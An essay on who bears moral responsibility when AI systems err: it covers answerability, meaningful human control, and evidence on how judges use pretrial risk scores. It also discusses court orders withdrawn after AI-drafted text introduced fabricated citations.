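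Kiener thinks that answerability itself doesn't come in degrees. But a larger contribution can give someone a stronger obligation to answer, and a victim may reasonably approach that person first.

### Too many people to ask

Kiener argues that having so many responsible people creates a dilemma. Society can't in practice hold everyone who contributed to an AI system's mistake answerable, but picking out only some of them would be arbitrary and unjust.

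The second half of the dilemma seems too strong, because Kiener himself allows victims to start with the people who contributed most. A defendant who first questions the judge who signed the order is not choosing arbitrarily. The choice is harder when forty engineers each worked on a small part of a network, especially if theories of causation differ on who contributed more.

As one solution, Kiener had earlier proposed that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they take responsibility, much as people take on an obligation by making a promise. Only people who took part in developing or using the system can do this, since a stranger's declaration would mean little to the victims. Nobody can take on blame this way, because blame requires fault, and a military commander does nothing wrong just by announcing "blame me for whatever the weapon does".

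Critics object that declaring oneself responsible can't create responsibility. The abundance view gives Kiener a better answer than he had before. On this view, the person who steps forward was already answerable, along with many others, and the declaration only gives up the complaint that it is unfair to single them out. In *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, Kiener (2025) compares this to a state waiving its immunity, which lets a court hear a claim that the state could have blocked.

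It is less clear why anyone would volunteer to take responsibility. Nyholm (2025) observes that people's incentives differ for praise and blame, and presumably most would rather claim praise. Employers can address this by making answerability a condition of the job. For example, a court could require its chief administrator to answer to defendants for every error in the instrument's data. This would be closer to a duty of office than to a free declaration, but it would give defendants someone to ask.

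### Meaningful human control

Organisations can also design a system so that someone will be in a position to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend this under the name of meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. Engineers usually think a person controls a machine if the machine reliably responds to what the person does. Meaningful human control has two different conditions, which apply to the machine together with the people and organisations around it:

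- Tracking: the whole arrangement responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts.
- Tracing: for each relevant action, at least one person involved in design, development or use knows what the system can and can't do. This person also understands that others may hold them responsible for it, and is able to live up to that role. (The tracing account of culpable ignorance is a separate idea.)

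The arrangement in the judge case did not meet the tracking condition. The court detains people because they might not come back, and another person's missed court dates have no bearing on that. The arrangement could meet the condition even if the software couldn't detect such a mistake, because it would be enough for a clerk to check every missed date against the file.

In the driver case, responsibility is hard to trace because the knowledge, motivation and ability to prevent a crash may be split among different people. The driver badly wants to avoid a crash but may be unable to keep watching the road, while a manager may know how often the system misses stopped cars but not care enough to act. Tracing requires at least one person to have all three, such as a manager who has the failure data and the authority to withdraw hands-free mode. This manager must know the network's limits but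 doesn't have to be able to explain how it works.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the tracking condition to the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona. The legal process focused on the operator in the car, but they also name Uber, which chose to test features on public roads before those features were safe, and the state authorities, who allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies. They think Uber and the authorities both bear some moral blame, at least at first sight, and owe the victim's relatives and the public an explanation.

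The Uber case also exposes a weakness in the tracking condition, which doesn't specify whose reasons are relevant or which take priority, so someone has to decide. The car responded fairly well to Uber's wish to test quickly but fairly poorly to the pedestrian's interest in survival.

### Is answerability too thin to matter?

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) reports that neither answerability nor human control is widely accepted as a solution to the responsibility gap. One complaint about answerability is that it is too easy to satisfy. The engineers in the driver case might tell the family that they tested the system thoroughly, met every standard and don't know why it missed the car. If this is true, they have answered, but the family has learned very little and still has nobody to blame.

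*Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022) describes answerability as a conversation that people owe each other as equals, in which blame depends on the quality of the answer. A manager who has to explain why hands-free mode stayed on after engineers reported missed cars may not have a good answer. Strict answerability also entitles the family to an explanation without first having to prove carelessness, which helps when the maker has all the data. Kiener's book draws here on reverse burdens of proof in criminal law, under which the accused has to establish a defence.

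If the inquiry finds no fault, Kiener thinks there is no need for blame, and he challenges those who believe in the responsibility gap to say what blame would add. They can answer that blame makes people careful and helps victims get compensation. But having to explain oneself to a bereaved family is also a reason to be careful, and victims can be compensated without anyone being to blame. Kiener's argument seems stronger here. Still, he has not refuted Matthias's claim that some harms leave nobody to blame, because a dozen people could have to answer for a crash that none of them is to blame for.

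A sceptic may deny that strict answerability is a form of responsibility. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the argument about gaps to an older disagreement. Some philosophers think that facts about a person's control and knowledge settle whether the person is responsible, and that other people's reactions at best track those facts. They will probably say that the lorry driver has only a duty of decency. Others follow Peter Strawson, who in 1962 started from our practices of holding one another responsible. They can reply that the parents' demand for an answer is fitting, and that being responsible consists in such demands being fitting. Oimann and Tollon found no author who both sided with Strawson and believed in a responsibility gap.

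### What everyone owes, no one pays

The other complaint is practical. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for the actions of autonomous AI agents may spread so thinly that it will "lose its bite". For example, a judge can refer a defendant's complaint to the court administration, which can refer it to the vendor, which can reply that judges make the decisions.

The example of the three skipped checks shows that none of the people involved has an excuse, but this doesn't get the defendant an answer. Appeals to a general shared duty don't help the defendant much either. *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI* (Buddeberg, 2026) draws on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who argued that everyone whose actions help to sustain an unjust structure shares a duty to change it, whether or not they are to blame. That is a good reason for judges, vendors and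 officials to reform how courts use scores, but a jailed defendant still wouldn't know whom to write to.

The complaint has much less force if a court names one official in advance and gives defendants a right to a reply by a fixed date. The official also needs access to the facts. If the court has agreed to keep the vendor's formula secret, the official may be able to correct a wrong court date but can't explain a wrong weight in the formula. A court that intends to answer for its scores therefore has to negotiate disclosure before it buys the tool.

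## Must a judge or driver understand how the system works?

Even if the vendor in the judge case published its formula, few judges would have the time or training to study it. They may not need to, since people rely responsibly on many things they don't understand. Whether judges need to understand the formula affects who is to blame. If a good track record is enough, relying on a secret formula is not a fault in itself, and the judge's fault must lie elsewhere, such as in not opening the court file.

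### The case for relying on a good record

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they are still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. The philosopher Alex London argues from such examples that where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing is a better guide than a plausible explanation. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible because theory predicted that this would stop cancer returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) similarly argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people trust paracetamol because of clinical trials and the institutions behind them, although nobody fully understands how it works.

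Durán and Jongsma have developed this idea into a theory called computational reliabilism. According to Buijsman's *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026), the theory holds that people may believe an AI system's results if the system is a reliable process, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Reliability here includes sound design, good maintenance and agreement with expert knowledge, as well as test scores. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail this standard even if it did well in tests, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality.

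A system's track record is also evidence only about the question that someone tested. London discusses a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was correct because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of death. But a doctor who concluded from it that these patients needed less care could have killed them. Similarly, evidence that COMPAS helps officials plan supervision would not show that it helps judges choose sentences.

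Opponents of the reliability view point out that an accurate tool doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers the charge that preferring explainable systems is a "lethal prejudice" partly by noting that clinicians may prefer such systems to more accurate black boxes. A tool's accuracy doesn't help patients if their doctors ignore it.

Buijsman cites an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the two disagreed. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters did worse with an AI that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, and they put in less effort with the more accurate one. A court that wants to rely on a track record therefore needs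 the track record of judges using the tool, which may be quite different from the tool's own.

### What a good record tells a judge

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 defendants would reoffend if released. A risk tool flags 120 of these 200, along with 240 of the 800 who would not.

| | Would reoffend | Would not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 240 | 360 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 560 | 640 |
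| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A flagged defendant has a one-in-three chance of reoffending (120 out of 360), and an unflagged defendant has a one-in-eight chance (80 out of 640). Without the tool, the judge would know only that one defendant in five reoffends. The flag is therefore useful, and the judge can learn how useful it is from a follow-up study without seeing the formula. This tool scores 0.65 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, within the range of the real pretrial tools described earlier.

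But it isn't clear what "reliable" means here. The tool classifies 680 of the 1,000 defendants correctly, while a useless tool that flagged nobody would classify 800 correctly. Two thirds of the people this tool flags would not reoffend. Whether a one in three chance of reoffending justifies jailing someone is a moral and legal question that can't be answered from the record.

The judge also can't tell from the record whether this defendant is one of the 120. Knowing the formula wouldn't help with this, since the tool gives the same flag to the 120 and the 240. But knowing more about the tool would help the judge combine the flag with the rest of the file. Suppose the file lists three previous arrests. If the tool counted them, the one-in-three figure already partly reflects them, and a judge who treats them as a further reason for detention is counting them twice. If the tool didn't count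 them, they may well be a reason to think the risk is higher. And if the tool counted someone else's arrests, the defendant may not belong in the flagged group.

To resolve this, the judge needs to know what information went into the score and roughly how much each item mattered. That requires more than knowing the system's track record, but much less than fully understanding how it works.

### Justification without explanation

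Babic and colleagues think the demand for explanation is mostly a mistake. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. They give the example of John, who donates blood to find out whether he has caught a disease, because this is easier than seeing his doctor. His reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk.

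Software intended to explain a black box's decisions seldom provides anything like a motivating reason, according to Babic and colleagues. A popular program called LIME takes one decision, such as a refused loan, and builds a simple formula that would have given the same answer for that applicant. The formula may be different for the next applicant, just as a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere. The applicant therefore gets a rationalisation of the refusal.

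On this view, people need a justification for a decision rather than an understanding of how the system works. A patient low on the waiting list for a kidney should hear about medical need, the chance of a successful transplant, and fairness to other patients. Understanding the system wouldn't be enough. If an otherwise fair and transparent formula penalised patients who drive red sports cars, learning how it worked would make people trust it less.

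In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) likewise argue that justifiability serves fairness, trust and people's ability to contest decisions better than transparency does. They define justifiability as an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct. Babic and colleagues would leave moral reasoning to people, because they doubt that a machine can settle which values should take priority.

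They compare this to an appeal. An appeal court checks whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound. It doesn't try to discover what really led the judge to the decision, which the judge may not know either. Similarly, Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that human minds are opaque too, so if we trusted only transparent reasoners, we couldn't trust scientists. But Peters denies that reliability alone is enough. Developers must also have experts validate their models, monitor them in use, and provide explanations that are reasonably faithful to what the model does.

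The comparison with appeals works better for assessing decisions than for assessing people. If a detention is justifiable on grounds that the judge never considered, an appeal court could let it stand. But whether the judge deserves blame still depends partly on what the judge did and why. Babic and colleagues concede that a bribe would matter on appeal even if the written reasons were good.

The judge's decision to detain the defendant was unjustified because it rested on a false claim that the defendant had missed two court dates. Babic and colleagues say that the people responsible for an unjustified decision are blameworthy. That seems too broad, since it includes people who had no way of discovering the mistake, but this judge had the correct record.

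### Reasons owed to the defendant

Even if a decision is correct, the person it harms may have a right to know the grounds for it. Babic and colleagues think this right is strongest for sensitive decisions with serious consequences, such as automated legal judgments. When officials have to state their reasons, others can challenge those reasons, and the officials may think more carefully before deciding. Giving reasons also shows respect for the person, even when the decision stays the same.

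"The instrument rated you high" is a poor reason by these standards because the defendant can't dispute it without knowing what the instrument counted. The defendant could dispute a specific reason such as "You missed two court dates."

Buijsman proposes that what must be explainable is the final decision, not the AI system. Opaque systems are acceptable, even for important decisions, if they have a role that lets the human explain the outcome without referring to them. Presumably a judge could use one to find relevant documents and then reason from the documents. Buijsman would avoid systems that largely make the decision and leave a human to check it. (This is more permissive than the argument of Baum and colleagues that a person who disagrees with a system often can't be directly responsible without a suitable explanation of its output.)

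### Judge Judy and Judge Joe

The philosopher Isaac Taylor asks whether anything is lost when a judge merely passes on an algorithm's output, even if the output is as good as a human decision. Taylor imagines two judges. Judge Judy weighs each case and chooses a sentence. Judge Joe always imposes the sentence that an algorithm recommends, and the algorithm is as good as Judy at finding the right one.

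Taylor thinks that sentencing should express the community's condemnation of the crime, with a longer sentence expressing stronger condemnation. Joe chose to follow the algorithm, but the individual sentences don't reflect Joe's own reasoning or values. Taylor concludes that the sentences aren't really Joe's decisions and can't express Joe's condemnation. Whether Joe deserves blame for a bad sentence is a separate question from whose decision it was.

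Taylor's solution is a principle of meaningful public control. People with the standing to act for the political community must control sentencing decisions, which means having both the power and the willingness to make them. They don't have to be judges. A public agency could design the algorithm if its staff were responsible for the algorithm's recommendations, and a private company could design it under strict public limits. Joe therefore wouldn't need to understand the algorithm if suitable public officials controlled it. A secret formula that a company designed at its own discretion would probably fail the test.

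In a published reply, the philosopher Jesper Ryberg doubts that the sentencing process has to condemn anyone, since the conviction and the punishment may already do so. Algorithms might also bring benefits that outweigh the loss, such as more consistent sentences. Even if sentencing should condemn, Ryberg thinks Joe can do it. Judges still seem to condemn offenders when they impose fixed fines for minor offences, or sentences they personally think are wrong. Ryberg also imagines a president who apologises to a group that the state has wronged, and argues that the apology is genuine even if an algorithm calculates the group's compensation.

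These examples make it hard to argue that a judge must choose a sentence in order to condemn. They are less effective against the demand for public control, because a legislature sets fixed fines openly and voters can ask it to explain them. Ryberg's reply also sets accountability aside, so it doesn't affect the duty to give the defendant reasons. In the judge case, that duty matters more than condemnation, because no court has convicted the defendant yet and the judge has nothing to condemn.

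### Owning the decision

Susienka argues that someone must "bear the moral weight" of a life-changing decision, even if an AI would have reached the same conclusion as human experts. This means endorsing the decision as one's own, knowing what it will do to this particular person. A judge who only reports a system's output doesn't do this, and so denies the defendant the respect that people owe one another as moral agents. Susienka also doubts that letting judges override the system would solve the problem, because they would feel pressure to follow its output.

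Part of the argument is that defendants deserve a judgment about their own case rather than a report on people who resemble them in some respects, such as the one in three figure. But human judges also estimate risk from their experience of earlier defendants, so this can't be a complete objection to statistics. Susienka goes too far in claiming that probability gives no information about an individual case, since a judge can use it to decide how confident to be. The argument is stronger as a claim that a judge who knows the odds still has to look at this defendant's circumstances and take responsibility for the result.

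Jovchevski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about strong automation bias, in which someone follows a cue despite knowing of evidence against it. They distinguish two kinds of reasons. First-order reasons are about the case itself, such as the defendant's perfect attendance at court. Second-order reasons are about how far to trust a source, such as the instrument's record. A judge who says, "The file showed perfect attendance, but the instrument is usually right," has replaced the reasons that bear on detaining this person with a reason to trust the instrument. They think that isn't enough when someone's basic interests are at stake, because the human is there to treat the recommendation as open to challenge.

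They even suggest that a mistake made this way is more morally troubling than the same mistake by a fully autonomous system that people authorised to decide, because the human's presence makes it seem that somebody exercised moral judgment when nobody did.

Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that strong bias can undermine the user's autonomy. For example, a radiologist who is confident that a lump needs further tests, but discharges the patient because the system classifies it as benign, acts against their own belief. They acknowledge that this argument doesn't cover a radiologist who is unsure, who may reasonably keep trusting a good system after one mistake. But if the system keeps making mistakes and the radiologist's trust never changes, there is reason to doubt that the radiologist can still revise it. Institutions can contribute to this by demanding a long justification from anyone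 who departs from the system's recommendation.

Second-order reasons may sometimes be the best ones available. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, particularly when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at tasks they can't check in a reasonable time. But the judge can compare the score with the file in a few minutes. In the invented example, two thirds of the people the tool flags would not reoffend, so a judge would be wrong to call it "usually right" about them.

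### The case for automated sentencing

If Judge Joe's algorithm were better than Judge Judy, insisting on Judy would mean accepting more unjust sentences. Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, defends automated sentencing on this basis:

1. A properly designed system would come closer to the just sentence than human judges do.
2. We have a moral reason to use whichever method comes closest.
3. So, all else being equal, we should use the system.

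In support of the first premise, Thomsen argues that people are bad at weighing many factors at once and often rationalise their intuitions. But the system must not learn from past sentences, because many of those were probably too harsh. Programmers would write its rules by hand, following a theory of just punishment. Judges would still make some assessments for it, such as whether there were mitigating circumstances.

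Since philosophers disagree about just punishment, Thomsen suggests weighting the theories by how likely each is to be true. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 45%, 30% and 25%, and recommend 30, 180 and 135 days in prison. The weighted average is about 101 days. (A proper version would also reflect how bad each theory considers it to punish someone too much or too little.)

Thomsen answers the objection that such a system would be opaque by arguing that the public could have full access to the model. If the model was complicated, that would be because the theory of punishment was, and a human judge who applied the same theory would face the same difficulty. Human judges can't fully observe their own reasoning, whereas anyone with the expertise could verify that the system had applied its rules.

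This is a good answer to the charge of secrecy, but it doesn't support secret scores like the one in the judge case. The averaging also makes it harder to give the offender reasons, since 101 days isn't the right sentence under any of the three theories. The court could explain how it combined them, but that explanation is less satisfying than hearing why the crime deserves that sentence.

Thomsen worries instead that politicians who win votes by promising harsher punishment would influence the design of the system, and that judges could no longer soften the results. Thomsen therefore concludes that automated sentencing is desirable in principle but that it may be better not to attempt it.

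### What a driver needs to know

Drivers don't have to give reasons before they brake, but they do need to know when the system might fail. This is different from knowing how it works, since a driver who has never heard of neural networks can know that the system sometimes misses stopped cars. Even an engineer who understands the network's design in detail may be unable to say which stopped car it will miss.

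Buijsman describes how Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, causing cars to slow down in the middle of the highway. People generally discover such mistakes through extensive testing, because they don't understand the systems well enough to predict them. A driver would benefit from a warning about the moon, but not from a description of the neural network.

McGee, the driver in *Benavides*, wrongly expected the system to brake for a parked car. A clear statement that it might not stop for one could have corrected this mistake, but learning how the software classified images probably would not have.

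An overall failure rate is less useful. If a system misses one stopped car in 10,000, the driver still doesn't know whether it has detected the one ahead, just as the judge doesn't know whether a flagged defendant is among the 120. Such a low rate may also make watching the road seem unnecessary. But the driver can look to see whether a car is stopped ahead, so the duty to watch requires knowing only that the system can fail without warning.

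More specific knowledge can still affect how much blame the driver deserves. Suppose the maker had clearly warned that the system often misses stationary vehicles. A driver who saw the stopped car and waited for the system to brake would have been taking a known risk, which is close to recklessness. If the maker knew of the weakness and kept quiet, more of the blame would belong to the maker, because it could have corrected the false impression of the system's reliability that the driver got from months of smooth trips. If nobody knew, the maker's share would depend on whether reasonable testing would have revealed the problem.

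A judge who can't find out what went into a score can't combine it properly with the rest of the case file or give a reason that the defendant can contest, so relying on it heavily is a fault even if the score is right. Some or most of that fault may belong to the court if it requires judges to use the score without telling them what goes into it. A driver, by contrast, has no duty to know how the car detects obstacles, but can't use that ignorance as an excuse, because it didn't prevent the driver from watching the road.

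## Do judges rely too much on risk scores and AI drafts?

How heavily judges rely on risk scores affects who is to blame in the judge case. If scores sway nearly everyone who sees them, the judge has some excuse, and the court that put the score in the file bears more of the blame. That excuse is much weaker if judges routinely disregard scores.

### Agreement is not over-reliance

Counting how often judges follow a tool's recommendations is nearly useless on its own as a measure of reliance, because a judge and a tool working from the same criminal record will often reach the same conclusion separately. For example, a judge will probably release a first-time shoplifter whether or not a tool recommends it.

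Judges over-rely on a tool when they follow its wrong recommendations in cases they would have got right without it. Suppose a tool is wrong in 30 cases out of 100, and judges who see its recommendations follow 15 of the wrong ones. Because people also get hard cases wrong, judges who never saw the recommendations might have made the same mistake in 13 of those 30 cases. The tool would then account for a net increase of two bad decisions, rather than 15.

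Measuring over-reliance therefore requires comparing cases in which judges see the score with otherwise similar cases in which they don't. If a court orders scores only for its most worrying defendants, judges will be harsher in the cases with scores even if they never read the scores. The surest way to make the two sets of cases alike is to choose at random which cases get a score.

### The Dane County trial

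The first trial to do this in a working court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial. At an arrested person's first hearing, the judge either accepts a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demands cash bail. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses the person's age and criminal history but not race or gender. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime on separate six-level scales, and may also raise a flag for violent crime. A fixed formula then combines these results with local considerations to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

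The researchers had a recommendation for every case, but the judge received it in only about half of them, chosen at random. When the judge didn't see the recommendation, the decision matched it in just under 70% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect is probably between 2 and 10 points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges in the group with scores "follow" the recommendations 70% of the time, but "follow" is misleading because most of that agreement would have happened anyway.

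It is harder to find out whether the scores made decisions better or worse. The trial treats two kinds of decision as mistakes. A mistaken release is a signature bond for someone who is then arrested for a new crime. Unnecessary bail is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested for a new crime on a signature bond. Mistaken releases show up in the records, but unnecessary bail doesn't, because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

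Randomly assigning which cases come with a risk score solves this problem. Apart from chance differences, the share of people who would behave well on a signature bond is the same whether or not the judge has a score. Each of these people either got a signature bond and was recorded as behaving well, or got cash bail they didn't need. Suppose that 50 in every 100 people get a signature bond and behave well when the judge has no score, and 52 do when the judge has one. Unnecessary cash bail must then have fallen by two in every 100, even though nobody knows how common it was without the score.

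By this measure, the scores made no significant difference to the overall rate of mistakes, to mistaken releases or to unnecessary bail. The same was true for men and women, and for white and non-white defendants.

The trial also comes close to testing over-reliance directly. When the tool recommends cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, a judge can correct the error by accepting the bond. If seeing the recommendation made judges wrongly defer to it, they would make fewer of these corrections. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear change in how often judges made them, and judges who saw the score weren't noticeably better at knowing when to reject it.

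These results allow a rough estimate of the harm the scores did. In this trial every decision counts as right or wrong, so each decision that the score reversed either corrected a mistake or created one. If about six decisions in 100 changed to match the tool's advice and the rate of mistakes stayed the same, about three people in 100 got a worse decision because the judge saw the score, and about three got a better one. The real numbers could be higher, because some decisions may also have changed to go against the tool's advice. The estimates of mistakes are also uncertain.

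If the judge had always followed the tool, he or she would have imposed unnecessary bail on substantially more people, with no clear difference in mistaken releases. The tool never decided cases by itself, but its recommendations were on file, so the researchers could calculate limits on how it would have performed. Which is preferable depends on how bad one thinks each mistake is. If unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release, the evidence favours the judge. At lower ratios it is inconclusive, and it did not favour the tool at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

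Showing judges the recommendation seemed worthwhile only when the violence flag was on and the other two scores were fairly high. Even showing it only in those cases would have lowered the rate of mistakes by just one percentage point.

The trial has limits. Ben-Michael and colleagues use interim data from around 40% of the enrolled cases, and they present the analysis as an illustration of their statistical method, not as the trial's final result. Judges who see scores in half their cases may also learn to guess them in the other half, which would hide some of the tool's influence. And the trial mostly measures mistakes where the formula has the person's correct record but wrongly predicts what they will do. In the judge case, the score is instead based on someone else's missed court dates. Such mix-ups are presumably rare, and a trial that averages over all cases can't show how judges respond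 to them.

### When judges go their own way

Other field studies also find that judges often override risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise a study by the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac of a sentencing tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges often departed from the tool's advice, and its influence shrank over time. Complacency would have the opposite effect, since people usually check a reliable machine less as they grow used to it. Perhaps judges lost interest in the tool or went back to old habits.

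Judges didn't always improve on the tool's advice when they departed from it. An offender's age, marital status and employment predicted a more lenient sentence than the advice implied, but Black offenders got longer sentences than it implied. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that always following the tool would have shortened sentences and put fewer people in prison, but slightly increased reoffending. They had to assume that the people judges imprisoned would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, which may be wrong if judges noticed something dangerous that the score left out.

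Sometimes judges do notice such things. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2025) studied 62 judges in a court that assigned cases at random, so differences between the judges' results weren't due to their caseloads. Some judges did better than the algorithm. To find out how, the researchers collected details the algorithm hadn't used, such as aggravating circumstances, from case reports and trained a model to predict each judge's decisions.

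The extra details helped predict what the better judges did. These judges were less likely to release people who faced violent charges or had aggravating circumstances. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is not an especially good predictor of misconduct before trial. With only 62 judges, this evidence is suggestive, but it fits what one would expect, since an override helps when the judge knows something relevant that the tool doesn't. The correct attendance record in the judge case is an example of such information.

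Judges can also rely on a tool too little. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) built an algorithm to predict which defendants would misbehave before trial, mainly by missing court, and compared it with real bail decisions. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people charged with minor offenses and jailing low-risk people charged with serious ones. In simulations, the algorithm's choices could have reduced misconduct by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%.

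This seems to conflict with the Dane County finding that the tool would have done worse than the judge, but Kleinberg's group studied a different court and used a much more elaborate algorithm than the Public Safety Assessment. How much a judge should rely on a score depends on how good the tool is, and a judge has little way to tell when the formula is secret.

### Laboratory volunteers

Experiments with members of the public have found modest effects too. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) asked volunteers to predict how defendants would behave, with or without an algorithm's recommendation. Those who got one were more accurate than those who didn't, but significantly less accurate than the algorithm itself. The advice also affected predictions about high-risk Black and white defendants differently. In a second experiment, by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, volunteers who saw the algorithm's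 prediction changed their own in only 7% of cases.

These volunteers seem to have relied on the algorithm too little, whereas many of the pathologists and students described earlier gave in to wrong advice. These findings can be consistent, because someone can ignore good advice most of the time and still follow bad advice in the cases where it does harm. In experiments on automation bias, researchers deliberately give people wrong advice and count how many accept it. Average accuracy combines the cases where the advice was wrong with all the others.

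Judges still appear to take shortcuts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail, such as the charge, the person's record and local ties, but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In another experiment on bail, a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of 75.5% of participants. Judges may resist risk scores partly because they already have a shortcut they prefer.

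### How reassuring is this?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence so far doesn't suggest over-reliance, and that risk tools have had at most a modest effect on decisions before trial and at sentencing. They think the fading effect in Virginia should ease fears of automation bias. They add that the effect, where there is one, may not be harmful, citing a pooled analysis of 22 studies in which risk tools were associated with lower incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. That would cut an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%, which isn't trivial, but more than half of the studies were at serious risk of bias.

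Their conclusion fits the Dane County trial well. The frequency of overrides is weaker support for it, for the same reason that agreement is weak evidence of over-reliance. A judge who rejects 30% of a tool's recommendations could still be wrong to accept some of the others. Averages can also hide a few judges who accept every recommendation, if others reject nearly all of them.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that good studies cover only a few tools, overwhelmingly in the United States, and that longer studies might find that judges change over time. Their review also wasn't exhaustive. The simplicity of the tools may matter even more. Most add up a few familiar items, like age and previous arrests, and an experienced judge may feel able to second-guess them. Judges might defer more to a system that is more sophisticated or has a better reputation.

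Judges in Wisconsin and Virginia often decided against the tool, so a judge who detains someone because of a risk score can't easily claim that the score was impossible to resist. A particular judge could still have a good excuse, such as a court that punishes overrides or a caseload that leaves no time to read the file.

### From scores to drafts

Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model as a risk tool. They gave the open-source model Llama 3 the information that the Public Safety Assessment uses and asked it for a yes or no on bail. It too would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge did. More often, though, people in courts use language models for research and writing. Unlike a risk score, the resulting text may contain the facts, the law and the reasons for a decision, already in the form of an order.

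Evidence about risk scores may not apply to AI drafts. A judge can adopt a finished draft without changing it, but a score still leaves the judge to work out a decision and explain it. Checking a draft is also a different task, because it may contain dozens of claims, each of which could be false.

Judges have long worked from drafts by other people. In the ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame*, former federal judge Shira Scheindlin says that most judges discuss a case with their law clerks, tell them how they intend to decide, and have them write the first draft. The judge then reviews it carefully and often edits it heavily. Scheindlin adds that she has never heard of a judge or clerk making up a case or a quotation, whereas AI is known to do so. A reviewer who is used to human drafts may look for weak arguments and not think to check whether the cited cases exist.

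By 2025, invented material had begun to appear in American court orders. Above the Law's *Federal Judge Pulls Opinion With Fake Quotes* (2025) describes a Georgia state judge who signed an order based on fake cases. The order stood until an appeals court dealt with it. According to the article, the trouble lawyers already had with generative AI had spread to judges. Two federal judges then issued orders containing invented material within three weeks of each other, and both later explained in writing how it had happened.

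### Judge Neals's opinion

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors against CorMedix. His opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and attributed fake quotations to court opinions and the defendants. The defence lawyers pointed out the errors in a letter on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion.

In a letter for the Senate Judiciary Committee, Neals (2025) reports that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on the case. The intern told nobody and broke the rules of both the judge's chambers and the law school. Drafts in these chambers normally go through several rounds of review, including a citation check, but this one went onto the public docket before any review. Neals attributes the release to "human error".

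Neals also calls the episode "unforeseeable", which is only partly convincing. His chambers already prohibited generative AI in research and drafting, presumably because he foresaw that it could cause errors. He may not have foreseen that an intern would ignore the rule and that somebody would then publish the draft without reading it.

### Judge Wingate's orders and the Fifth Circuit

On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of the federal court in southern Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order blocking House Bill 1193, a 2025 state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. Teachers, students and others had sued over the law.

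*5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case* (Robinson, 2026) lists the appeal court's criticisms of the order. The order named as plaintiffs 11 people and organisations that had never been parties, and claimed without evidence that three institutions had already cancelled programmes because of the law. It attributed four phrases to the law, including "critical race theory", that aren't in its text. It relied on declarations from four people who don't appear in the record and may not exist.

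The state's lawyers reported the errors two days later. The court removed the order from public view and posted a corrected version with the original date and no explanation. When the state asked it to restore the original to the docket, the court refused and called the mistakes "clerical". The original remained available only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

The corrected version also cited a case that doesn't exist, which Arrington (2026) names as *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk* in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*. Robinson notes that the news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned the citation in July 2025.

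Wingate (2025) explained in October that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and writing tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to gather public information about the case. As in New Jersey, the order was an early draft that should never have reached the docket. Wingate called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight" and wrote that "clerical" meant a failure to confirm facts, not a flaw in the legal reasoning or the result.

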